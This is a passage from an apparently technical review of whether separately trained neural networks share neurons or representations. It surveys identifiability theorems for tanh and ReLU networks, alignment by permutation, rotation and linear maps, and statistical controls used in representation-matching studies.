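In the vision models, matching without the rotation only reduced the barrier, and adding the rotation removed it. This fits the earlier evidence that directions in the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Theus and colleagues also found that learning hardly changed the permutations of neurons and heads that weight matching had produced. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, so the barrier that remained after weight matching was not a sign of wrongly paired neurons.

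Activation matching lowered the barrier between the two language models only from 4.35 to 4.04, but a better alignment lowered it to 0.41 without changing either model's function. Most of the original barrier therefore came from how the models arranged their computations rather than from differences in what they had learned. Activation matching alone would have made the models seem to have little in common.

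## When theory says two networks' neurons must agree

Experiments show how closely the neurons of trained networks match, but not whether they had to match. Some mathematicians have studied whether networks that compute the same function must have the same neurons, and others whether networks that minimize the same training loss must have the same representation, at least up to some class of mappings. The answers differ, and both depend on assumptions that trained networks only partly meet.

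### Tanh networks without spare neurons

Consider a network with one input and h tanh neurons,

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

In 1992, Sussmann proved that f determines the neurons, up to their order and sign, if the network has no redundant ones. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result. A network is "reducible" if at least one of these conditions holds:

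- a neuron's outgoing weight a is zero
- a neuron's incoming weight b is zero, so its output is constant
- two neurons have the same b and c
- two neurons have the same b and c except that both signs are reversed

For example, 3·tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(−2x − 1) + 5·tanh(0.5) equals 2·tanh(2x + 1) plus about 2.31, so one neuron and a constant can replace the three neurons. Sussmann showed that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller one can compute the same function. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, we can turn one into the other by reordering neurons and flipping signs.

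To see why, let x take complex values. Then tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at points that all have real part −c/b, and the closest lie π/(2|b|) from the real axis. If several neurons have the same −c/b, the one with the largest |b| has the point closest to the axis, and no other neuron becomes infinite there. The position of this point gives c/b and |b|, and how fast f grows around it gives a/b. These values determine a, b and c up to a common sign. We can then subtract this neuron from f and repeat the process for the next.

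*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the result to any number of layers under some technical conditions. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) removed most of these conditions, including the requirement that every neuron connect to every neuron in the next layer.

Spare neurons weaken the guarantee. Theiss and colleagues show that a tanh network with one hidden layer and more neurons than it needs still contains every neuron of the smallest network that computes the same function, possibly in several copies or with its sign flipped. The other neurons may be constant, have no effect or cancel each other out. If a function needs ten neurons and two networks each use 100 to compute it, the theory guarantees only ten matching pairs.

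Randomly drawn weights produce a reducible network with probability zero, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not choose weights at random and may favor these simpler solutions. He also proved that all equivalent weight settings of a reducible network are connected. A spare neuron can gradually take over another's role, which lets two neurons trade places without changing the network's function. If at least half the neurons are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent settings. Two networks may therefore have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them and none along a bent path.

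### ReLU networks and their folds

A ReLU neuron creates a fold in the network's function where the neuron's weighted sum crosses zero and the slope changes. If the network has two inputs, a first-layer neuron's fold is a straight line, and the line's position determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Folds from deeper neurons bend where they cross folds from earlier layers, and these bends can reveal which layer a fold comes from.

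Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used these folds to prove a uniqueness theorem. It covers networks with one output and at least two inputs, in which no layer is wider than the one before and each hidden layer has at least two neurons. For every such architecture, there is a network whose function determines its neurons up to order and positive scaling among "general" networks of the same architecture, even if we know the function only on a bounded region. General networks exclude degenerate cases, such as two neurons whose linear functions are multiples of each other. Random weights avoid these cases with probability 1.

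The theorem proves only that such networks exist, not that most ReLU networks are like this. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the exceptions make up a non-negligible share of all weight settings. One simple exception is a network with a second-layer neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLU neurons and are never negative, so it always outputs zero, whatever the exact values of those weights.

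For a single hidden layer, the picture is nearly complete. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that an arbitrarily small change of weights can turn any network into one with no equivalents except reorderings and rescalings. Apart from obvious redundancies such as duplicates, every other equivalence comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. In one of his examples, these two networks agree for all x and y:

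ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Each neuron in one network has the same fold as a neuron in the other but is active on the opposite side of it. If their weighted sum is normally distributed around zero, their correlation is about −0.47, so a matching study would miss the relationship. The example works only because the incoming weights of the three neurons add up to exactly zero. But Theiss and colleagues show that the same ambiguity limits what can be guaranteed for wider networks. Every fold needed to compute the function must reappear, though the neuron may be active on either side of it.

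According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the sets of equivalent weights for deeper ReLU networks remain largely uncharacterized. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) points out that equivalent networks may have different numbers of layers. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one, but both clip x to the range from 0 to 1. Comparing such networks layer by layer makes little sense.

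### Two networks that both compute x

The following pair of networks shows that the same function can come from hidden layers that not even a linear map can relate exactly:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 = x

| Input x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(−x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
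| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At x = 0, both neurons of the first network output zero, so any linear map of their outputs also gives zero, but ReLU(x + 1) is 1 there. Adding a constant doesn't help. Matching ReLU(x + 1) at 0 and −1 requires a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 on ReLU(−x), which makes the prediction at −2 equal to −1 instead of 0. Any weighted sum of the first network's neurons can change slope only at 0, but the second network's neurons change slope at −1.

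The mismatch is small on these five inputs. Pairing the neurons in their existing order gives correlations of 0.94 and 0.88, which would be considered good in most matching studies. With the shift of 5 used earlier, one neuron was silent on every input and had no counterpart.

The pair violates Phuong and Lampert's assumptions because the hidden layer is wider than the input and the two neurons' weighted sums, x and −x, are multiples of each other. The second violation matters more, because adding an input that the networks ignore would fix the widths, but the two neurons' folds would still cancel and the function would contain no trace of where they were. Random weights would almost never cancel like this, but training might produce something close to it if a network has to pass a value through a ReLU layer unchanged.

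### What a preference for small weights adds

With no nonlinearity, the next layer can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer, so the network's function barely constrains the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) illustrated this in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using networks with two layers of weights. They chose weights so that the hidden representations of the inputs formed the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

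The optimal solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same hidden representation, up to a rotation. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights limits the possible representations, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not.

A penalty on the sum of the squared weights and hidden biases similarly favors the original network over the shifted one, though both compute x. The sum is 4 for the original and 6 for the shifted network, or 5.66 if we rescale the shifted network's neurons to make the sum as small as possible. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the sum is 4 for both networks, so the penalty doesn't distinguish them.

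Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a network give the same similarities between inputs, whatever the width, and each feature counts toward those similarities in proportion to its contribution to the function. Without a penalty on weight size, spare neurons allow almost any pattern of similarities. With ten inputs in general position and at least nine input dimensions, 44 spare neurons are enough to make the pattern correlate almost perfectly with any other, positively or negatively, without changing the function.

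### The same objective, up to a mapping class

What training determines therefore depends partly on the loss. Researchers call a representation identifiable up to a class of mappings if, for any two networks that minimize the expected loss, some mapping in the class turns one network's representation into the other's. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues relax this by allowing a distance of up to ε between the two representations after the mapping. They distinguish this consistency between training runs from recovery of the real factors behind the data, since two networks could agree perfectly on a representation that doesn't correspond to any of those factors.

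For the last layer before the output, Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that the representation is identifiable up to a linear map. As Nelson and colleagues restate it, the theorem applies to classifiers and to language models that predict the next token. Let h(x) be the final activation vector for input x, and let u_y be the output weights for label or token y. The model's log probability for y is

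log p(y | x) = h(x)·u_y − A(x),

where A(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a second model, with h′ and u′, gives the same probabilities, we can compare each label with a reference label 0 to remove A(x):

h(x)·(u_y − u₀) = h′(x)·(u′_y − u′₀).

For n-dimensional vectors, choose n labels and stack the differences u_y − u₀ as the rows of a matrix U, and likewise U′. Then U h(x) = U′ h′(x), and if U is invertible,

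h(x) = U⁻¹U′ h′(x).

The same matrix U⁻¹U′ works for every input, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. The probabilities can't determine which linear map, because all the products stay the same if we multiply every h(x) by an invertible matrix and every u_y by its inverse transpose.

The theorem requires n linearly independent differences between labels. Language models usually meet this condition because they have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent differences, so the theorem doesn't cover its final layer if that layer has more than nine neurons.

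### Intermediate layers

Earlier layers are harder, because what follows them is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues assume that two trained networks give identical outputs and that the part of each network after the layer in question hardly distorts distances. More precisely, it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Going forward through one network to the output and backward through the other then links the two layers by a mapping that nearly preserves distances. The only mappings that preserve distances exactly are rigid motions, which combine a rotation with a shift. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the layers agree up to a rigid motion and an error of

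ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The bound becomes loose quickly. The square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, and 0.46 for 10%. The proof also requires that the later layers be invertible, but ReLU layers that set many values to zero can give the same output for different activations.

To test the theorem, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. They replaced ReLU with a version that multiplies negative values by a number α instead of setting them to zero, which limits the distortion of the three-layer decoder to a factor of 1/α³. Representations from separate training runs agreed better when distortion was lower, as predicted.

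Independent component analysis (ICA) can go further and pick out individual axes. It searches for directions along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible, usually by finding those whose distributions are least like a normal distribution. Suppose two independent signals a and b each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. Their kurtosis is 1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The mixture (a + b)/√2 has a kurtosis of 2, which is closer to normal, so ICA selects a and b as the axes. If both signals were normally distributed, every rotation would look the same and ICA could not identify the original axes.

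Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations nearly agree up to a linear map, applying ICA to each separately makes them nearly agree up to a signed permutation. This permutation matches the components that ICA finds, which are usually mixtures of neurons, so the result doesn't imply that the neurons themselves match.

The next table repeats the earlier errors for Pythia-160M and ResNet-18 and adds results for ICA and for two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of their input. One of these pairs compares models of different sizes. The last column shows the share of the gap between the permutation and rigid-motion errors that ICA closed.

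| Models compared | Permutation | Rigid motion and scale | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 (25%) |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 (59%) |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 (38%) |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 (40%) |

Nelson and colleagues regard these results as confirming the theory, but the results match it only loosely. The theory allows any linear difference between the final layers of language models and predicts nearly rigid agreement for autoencoders, so the linear map should help most with Pythia. Instead, it lowered Pythia's error by only 13% compared with the rigid motion, and the autoencoders' errors by 54% to 67%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ε may be large, but nobody has measured the distortion in these models. The ICA result is more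 encouraging because ICA adjusts each model without using the other, so its gains suggest that some axes recur between training runs even where the original coordinates match poorly.

### When optimal neurons are unique

Requiring activations to be nonnegative can make the original neurons unique. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) studies representations from which a weighted sum must recover certain targets. The optimal ones minimize total squared activity plus a penalty on the squared output weights. Rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the output weights changes neither term, but a rotation that makes any activation negative isn't allowed.

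Take two neurons and two inputs, and rotate the activations by about 27 degrees:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| Input B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both versions have the same lengths and inner products, and neither has a negative activation, so they are equally good, and two training runs could find different neurons. Suppose instead that input A activates only neuron 1 and input B activates only neuron 2. Any rotation of less than 90 degrees, in either direction, would make one of the activations negative, so the only change still allowed is swapping the two neurons.

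Dorrell and colleagues generalize this to any number of neurons, provided the neurons' tuning curves, which describe how each neuron responds across inputs, differ enough from one another. Specifically, if each input's activation vector is a point, the convex hull of these points (the solid shape they span) must contain an ellipsoid that is centered on the average activation and just touches zero for every neuron. A further condition limits where the ellipsoid may touch the hull's boundary. Dorrell and colleagues prove that when these conditions hold, any rotation that keeps all activations nonnegative is a permutation. They conjecture that the conditions are also necessary.

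A simpler requirement follows from the two-neuron case. On a finite set of inputs, the neurons can be unique only if, for every pair, each neuron is inactive on some input that activates the other. Otherwise a small rotation of the pair would keep both nonnegative. Exact duplicates always fail this test. Rotating two copies of a neuron by 45 degrees gives one neuron that is always inactive and one √2 times as active, and leaves the objective unchanged.

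Dorrell and colleagues apply their condition to grid cells, neurons in the brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Grid cells come in groups with different spacings. The condition holds for two cells from different groups unless the spatial frequency of one is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. This would explain why the brain keeps the groups in separate neurons instead of mixing them.

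The theory also suggests why random rotation lowers matching scores in convolutional layers with ReLU but had no detectable effect on the class token of vision transformers. ReLU activations are never negative, while coordinates of the residual stream can have either sign. Nonnegative activations, together with a preference for low activity, could lead two networks to the same axes if the inputs are varied enough.

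However, it is unclear how far this applies to the networks researchers have matched. Standard training penalizes weights more often than activity. Dorrell and colleagues' guarantee that every locally optimal pattern of similarities is globally optimal also requires more neurons than inputs, though they can relax this in some cases, but AlexNet has far fewer channels in each layer than training images. The ellipsoid condition is also often computationally intractable to check.

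### From exact theorems to trained networks

The uniqueness theorems for tanh and ReLU networks assume that two functions agree everywhere, or at least throughout some region, but training only compares a network's outputs with the right answers on a finite set of examples. As Vlačić and Bölcskei note, agreement on a finite set can only leave more possible networks than agreement everywhere. Nelson and colleagues also assume infinite data and a perfectly minimized loss, and leave finite samples and imperfect optimization to later work.

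Trained copies don't compute the same function. The four AlexNets, for example, were almost equally accurate but may have made different mistakes. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and others that two language models can make very similar predictions and still have quite different final layers, if similarity between predictions is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure closely related to the training loss. Other measures do guarantee that models with similar predictions have similar representations.

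Two tanh networks can have different neurons even when their outputs are almost equal. Let a and b be two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance that range from −1 to 1. One network has the neurons tanh(0.1a) and tanh(0.1b), and the other has tanh(0.1(a + b)/√2) and tanh(0.1(a − b)/√2). Because tanh(z) is almost equal to z when z is small, both networks can output a almost exactly, and their outputs never differ by more than about 0.003. Yet no neuron has a correlation above about 0.71 with any neuron in the other network, as in the earlier example with the sum and difference of two signals. Sussmann's theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only to networks whose functions are exactly equal.

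## What a failed one-to-one match shows about whether representations are shared

When the best permutation predicts a layer badly, Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned different features, or that a one-to-one mapping may be too simple to capture how the two layers relate.

### Why a failed match does not prove different features

A failed one-to-one match doesn't show that two networks learned different features. Different features would prevent a permutation from fitting, but other things can too. For example, a randomly rotated copy of a layer holds exactly the same information as the original, but its coordinates match the original neurons badly.

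A failed one-to-one match nearly rules out the hypothesis that two networks have the same neurons, but it barely helps us tell whether they have the same features spread differently over their neurons or have different features. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose these three hypotheses start out equally likely, and a permutation would fail to match the networks with probability 5% under the first, 95% under the second and 100% under the third. After a failure, their probabilities are 2.5%, 47.5% and 50%.

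Li and colleagues drew one stronger conclusion, that the networks share a core of features while some rare features appear in only some of them. Their evidence is that some channels had no close counterpart even when channels could share partners. But a feature can seem to have no counterpart because the matching missed it, or because too few networks were compared. A feature that appears in 30% of training runs has a 34% chance (0.7³) of being missing from all three of the other networks. With ten other networks, the chance falls to about 3%. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures recurrence for sparse autoencoder features by counting how many other training runs contain each feature of an anchor run.

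The word "unique" adds to the confusion because its two senses lead to opposite predictions. Li and colleagues call representations unique when they are not convergent, meaning that one network has learned something the other lacks. In identifiability theory, a solution is unique if every training run reaches it, apart from a permitted transformation. If a layer's neurons were unique up to reordering in this second sense, a permutation would fit perfectly.

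### What a failed match does establish

A failed match shows that one layer's neurons are not a reordering of the other's, at least on the inputs and by the measure used. We can be confident of this because activation matching always finds the best permutation, which weight matching does not guarantee.

Sampling error is rarely a serious objection either. A correlation of 0.3 measured on 50,000 independent images has a standard error of about 0.004, so the true correlation is very unlikely to be near 0.9.

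A failed one-to-one match contradicts any claim that every neuron recurs in every training run, since a single neuron without a counterpart would be enough to refute it. The failure is compatible with the weaker claims that many neurons recur, or that every feature recurs in some form.

A failed match also doesn't show that the networks behave differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared functional and representational similarity using rotations, rotations with scaling, and affine maps (linear maps plus a constant). As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of high functional similarity also approached 1, but functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low.

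### What each pattern of results supports

Fitting several mapping classes to the same pair of layers narrows down the explanations for a failed one-to-one match. In the table, we assume that every mapping is scored on held-out inputs, and "only" means that the stricter mappings in the rows above do not fit.

| Result | What we may infer | AlexNet layers in Li and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
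| A permutation fits | The layers have the same neurons in a different order | Many channels of layer 1, fewer of layer 2 |
| Only a sparse map fits | Small groups of neurons carry the same signals but divide them differently | Other channels of layer 1, and perhaps some of layer 2 |
| Only a rotation fits | The distances and angles between inputs agree, but the axes differ | Not tested |
| Only a dense linear map fits | One layer's information is linearly recoverable from the other, perhaps in different proportions | No clear case |
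| No linear map fits | Undecided | Layers 3 to 5 |

Neurons in the same layer can belong in different rows, as in the first two layers of AlexNet. Li and colleagues interpret the code as "local" where channels match one-to-one, and as "slightly distributed" where a few channels in one network predict a channel in the other. If prediction had required a dense map, they would have called the code "fully distributed", with each neuron being only one axis of a large subspace. The evidence for a slightly distributed code is weaker in the second layer, where the sparse map left most of the variance unexplained.

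A dense linear map can succeed even when two networks share few of their dimensions. Suppose ten dimensions carry 90% of the variance in both networks and agree perfectly, while another 990 carry the remaining 10% and have nothing in common. A linear map then explains 90% of the variance, although 99% of the dimensions differ. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, makes this point about comparisons between image networks and the brain. Low-variance dimensions have little effect on measures that weight dimensions by their variance, so two systems can score high even if each has many dimensions that the other lacks.

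### When no linear map fits

The last row of the table leaves at least five possibilities open.

Two networks' representations may be related nonlinearly. Superposition, for example, can prevent any linear map from recovering the features they share. Two networks can also have the same inputs as nearest neighbors but place them at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern between vision and language models. The overlap in nearest neighbors was well above chance and tended to rise with the models' capability. When the comparison also required the distances to match, the scores fell and the trend flattened.

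A neuron's counterpart may be in an earlier or later layer of the other network. Searching more layers can find it, but also makes chance matches more likely.

**Poor fitting.** The mapping may be badly trained, as the reported losses suggest for layers 3 to 5.

A match can fail because it was fitted on too little data. With fewer inputs than neurons, the data don't determine the whole mapping. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) fitted rotations between layers of 512 neurons, in some cases from only 100 inputs. Those inputs span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions, so the rotation of the other dimensions is arbitrary. The mapping can then fail on new inputs that extend into those other dimensions, even if a perfect rotation exists. The study treated its fits with 100 and 500 inputs as stress tests and relied mainly on those with 1,000 or 5,000.

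In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks with different training histories received the same 10,000 further updates. Their average accuracies ended at 98.60% and 98.48%, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on only 2.74% of predictions. The study's score for the remaining difference between their hidden layers was 0.153 (95% interval 0.144 to 0.164), so the effect of the earlier training had not disappeared. We cannot tell from a score like this whether the networks had different features or the same features arranged differently.

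The direction of prediction also matters. Braun and colleagues compared linear networks in which some hidden layers kept only what the task required, while others could hold additional structure. Among networks computing the same function, linear prediction was worst when layers of the first kind were used to predict layers of the second. The fit depended mainly on the kinds of solution the networks had found, not on whether they computed the same function. A linear map that fails in one direction may therefore mean only that the target layer contains additional structure.

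We can test most of these explanations in turn by solving the fit exactly, adding data until the held-out error stops falling, trying neighboring layers, predicting in both directions, and training a nonlinear predictor. If none of these reveals a match, a real difference in the representations becomes the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues did not run this sequence of tests for layers 3 to 5, so the question remains open for those layers.

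### A good match can also mislead

Two neurons with highly correlated activations respond alike, but they may affect their networks' outputs differently. Suppose two networks each have a neuron that computes ReLU(x), with an outgoing weight of 1 in one network and −1 in the other. The neurons' correlation is 1, but removing them changes the networks' outputs in opposite directions.

Two neurons that agree on one set of inputs may not agree on others. For example, a neuron that outputs ReLU(x) and one in a deeper layer that outputs |x| have a correlation of 1 if x is always positive, but only 0.45 if x is evenly spread between −1 and 1.

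In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) directly tested whether matched sparse autoencoder features have the same effect in two pretrained vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, he trained five autoencoders on one layer of one model from different random starts. He then paired their features one-to-one by how similar the directions they add to the layer were.

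For each pair, he removed one feature from the layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change δ in its output. He then did the same with the matched feature to obtain δ′. The error of the pair is

Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over images that had trained none of the autoencoders. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A matched feature that changes the output in the right direction but by only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

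| Setting | Matched pairs | Pairs with closely matching directions | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The third column counts pairs whose features had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the directions they add to the layer and the directions they respond to. Every pair that passed was in this group, but even there, 208 of the 512 pairs in the first setting failed.

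Similar directions are not enough because the features may be active on different parts of an image. Let c be the cosine similarity of the directions the two features add, ρ the cosine similarity of their activations, and g the ratio of the sizes of their activations. The difference between what the two features add to the layer, measured in the same way as the output error, is

1 + g² − 2gcρ.

When g = 1, this is 2 − 2cρ, which has the same form as the error from copying one standardized neuron to predict another. With c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.8, it is about 0.46, so two nearly parallel features can still make quite different contributions.

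Comparing these contributions predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one exception, the difference was only 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and this gap remained on a new set of images, so later layers can amplify a small difference. The experiment used autoencoder features, not neurons, but the same caution probably applies more strongly to matching neurons by activation, which ignores what a neuron adds to the next layer.

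### Controls against false matches

Shuffled inputs, held-out data and untrained networks help to show whether a positive result is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn the first of these controls into a calibrated score. They compute the similarity after each of, for example, 200 shuffles. Let τ be the value that only about 5% of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is

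s_cal = max{ (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 },

where s is the observed score and s_max is the highest possible one. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below τ becomes 0. If the best permutation has an average correlation of 0.40 and τ is 0.13, the calibrated score is 0.27/0.87, or 0.31.

The correction matters most when the chance level differs between the networks under comparison. For linear CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotations, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average after shuffling as

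√(d_A d_B) / (M − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 for two layers of 100 effective dimensions and 0.34 for two of 350, so higher-dimensional layers look more alike even when they are unrelated. One-to-one matching has less of this problem. By the earlier formula, its chance level with 1,000 independent inputs rises only from 0.11 to 0.13 as the width grows from 512 to 4,096 neurons. Searching all the neurons in 24 layers of the wider network instead of one raises it to 0.15.

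To correct for reporting only the best of many layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs in the same way for every layer and take the best pair again after each shuffle. When they applied this to comparisons of vision models with language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a measure of shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry.

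Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the best layer pair can create or reverse a trend. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and a larger pair scores 0.60 with a chance level of 0.34. After calibration, the scores are 0.44 and 0.39, which reverses their order. The layer that sets the chance level need not be the one with the highest score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its sign. A calibrated score is good evidence that some relation exists, but comparing calibrated scores across models requires more care.

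Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so for recordings ordered in time, *The Platonic Brain* (2026) uses the sliding comparison described earlier.

A score above the shuffled level can come from architecture alone. *Contravariance Theory* notes that networks with random weights often predict brain responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The gap between the scores of trained and untrained networks is therefore better evidence of shared learning than the trained score by itself.

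### Controls against false mismatches

None of these controls can show that a failed match reflects a real difference. A calibrated score of zero means the method couldn't distinguish the layers' similarity from chance, perhaps because it can't detect the kind of similarity they have. To interpret a failure, we need to know how the method scores networks that do share representations.

The simplest check compares a network with an altered copy of itself. Karl Li reordered and rescaled the features of each autoencoder without changing what they contribute. His method recovered every reordering, and all 640 tested pairs passed. He also made copies in which each feature kept the direction it adds to the layer but responded to another feature's inputs. Matching by direction still gave every pair a perfect score, but none passed the test of effects. Together, these checks show that the method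 can find a match that exists and reject pairs that match only in direction.

A same-network ceiling is especially important when the method involves training. If two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model disagree, we can't attribute a similar disagreement across two models to differences between those models. In Karl Li's three settings, only 20%, 52% and 79% of the matched features had closely matching directions, even though each setting involved a single model. If a comparison of two different networks under the conditions of the first setting also found close matches for 20% of features, that figure alone would not show that the networks had different features, because comparing a network with itself gave the same result.

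Raw activations need no such allowance for training noise, because a fixed network gives the same activations each time it processes the same input. Their ceiling is therefore 1. A more useful ceiling comes from planted features, which are signals researchers put into both networks or data sets. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* uses toy models with such features. The models' neurons matched badly although many of their features were known to be the same, so a similarly low score between real networks can't rule out shared features.

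Gröger and colleagues planted a shared signal in synthetic data and found that their calibrated scores detected it more often as it got stronger, while false alarms stayed at or below 5%. A failed match would be more informative if researchers reported the weakest planted feature their method could detect under the same conditions.

Planted features can also reveal when a mapping overstates agreement. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) used synthetic data with a known level of agreement. When the two sides shared all their structure, a flexible alignment method raised the measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, closer to the true value of 1. But when the two sides share less, the same kind of method can raise the measured agreement above the true value. A noise ceiling, which estimates the best score possible with noisy data, did not distinguish the two cases.

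### Is a feature shared if it appears only after a rotation?

If a rotation fits and a permutation doesn't, one network's features appear in the other only as combinations of neurons. Even with every control in place, researchers can agree on that result and still disagree about whether to call the representations shared. Khosla and Williams describe the corresponding debate in neuroscience as "tuning matters" against "geometry is all you need", where tuning means what each neuron responds to.

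Such features arguably count as shared because the next layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a feature from a combination of neurons as easily as from one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) extends the earlier result about final layers to networks that agree only approximately. If two networks produce nearly the same output scores through a linear readout, their hidden states must be nearly related by a linear map, with an error that depends on the readout. The paper concludes that claims about a representation, as opposed to its coordinates, should remain true after such a map is applied.

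Shi and colleagues add a reason to regard some of these differences as accidents. They analyzed linear autoencoders trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Two runs with different starting weights can reconstruct the data equally well, yet they almost surely end up representing the inputs at different distances from each other, however much data they receive. This difference comes from the starting weights, and a penalty on large weights removes it, so it would be odd to say that the two networks had learned different features. However, several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

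The argument against calling representations shared when their neurons don't match one-to-one is that a neuron's nonlinearity acts on that neuron alone. Suppose one network has a neuron for cars and another for dogs, while a second network has neurons for their sum and difference. The second network has no "car neuron". Removing either of its neurons would affect both cars and dogs, and an alarm attached to the first network's car neuron would not work if moved to that neuron's best match in the second. An explanation of a single neuron therefore applies to another network only if that network has the same neuron.

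A theorem in *Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, suggests that the two sides may have less to disagree about in ReLU layers. If the weighted sums of two networks are related exactly by an affine map in each of two consecutive layers, then every "used" neuron in the first of those layers has its own counterpart in the other network, apart from scale. A neuron is used if its nonlinearity affects the next layer for the inputs in the task.

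The example with sums and differences shows why. The weighted sums are a and b in one network and (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 in the other, so a rotation relates them exactly. The first network's ReLU neurons create folds along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and the second network's along a = −b and a = b. A linear map between the next layers cannot move a fold, so it can't match those layers if they depend on these folds.

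Yamins and Nayebi also give a lower bound on the share of neurons that must match. If a layer has 100 neurons and no network of the same design can solve the task using fewer than 60 in that layer, at least 60% of the neurons have counterparts. If the task needs only ten, the bound is 10%. Another version of the theorem allows small errors in the affine maps and guarantees approximate matches.

It isn't clear how closely trained networks meet these conditions. In Thobani and colleagues' copies of AlexNet, the weighted sums were close to linearly related, but soft matching scores were low. Either the linear relations were not close enough for the theorem to apply, or the task did not force the networks to use many of their neurons. Measuring both in the same pair of networks would help decide between these explanations.

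The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, which has no individual neurons whose explanations could fail to transfer. It therefore makes sense to count a feature there as shared if a rotation reveals it. In a ReLU layer, finding such a rotation shows that the networks share information, but not that they share the neurons someone may want to explain. Shi and colleagues propose describing what two models share by listing all the criteria they meet, from agreement about neighbors to agreement about every distance. On that view, a claim that a feature is shared is incomplete unless it specifies the allowed transformation.
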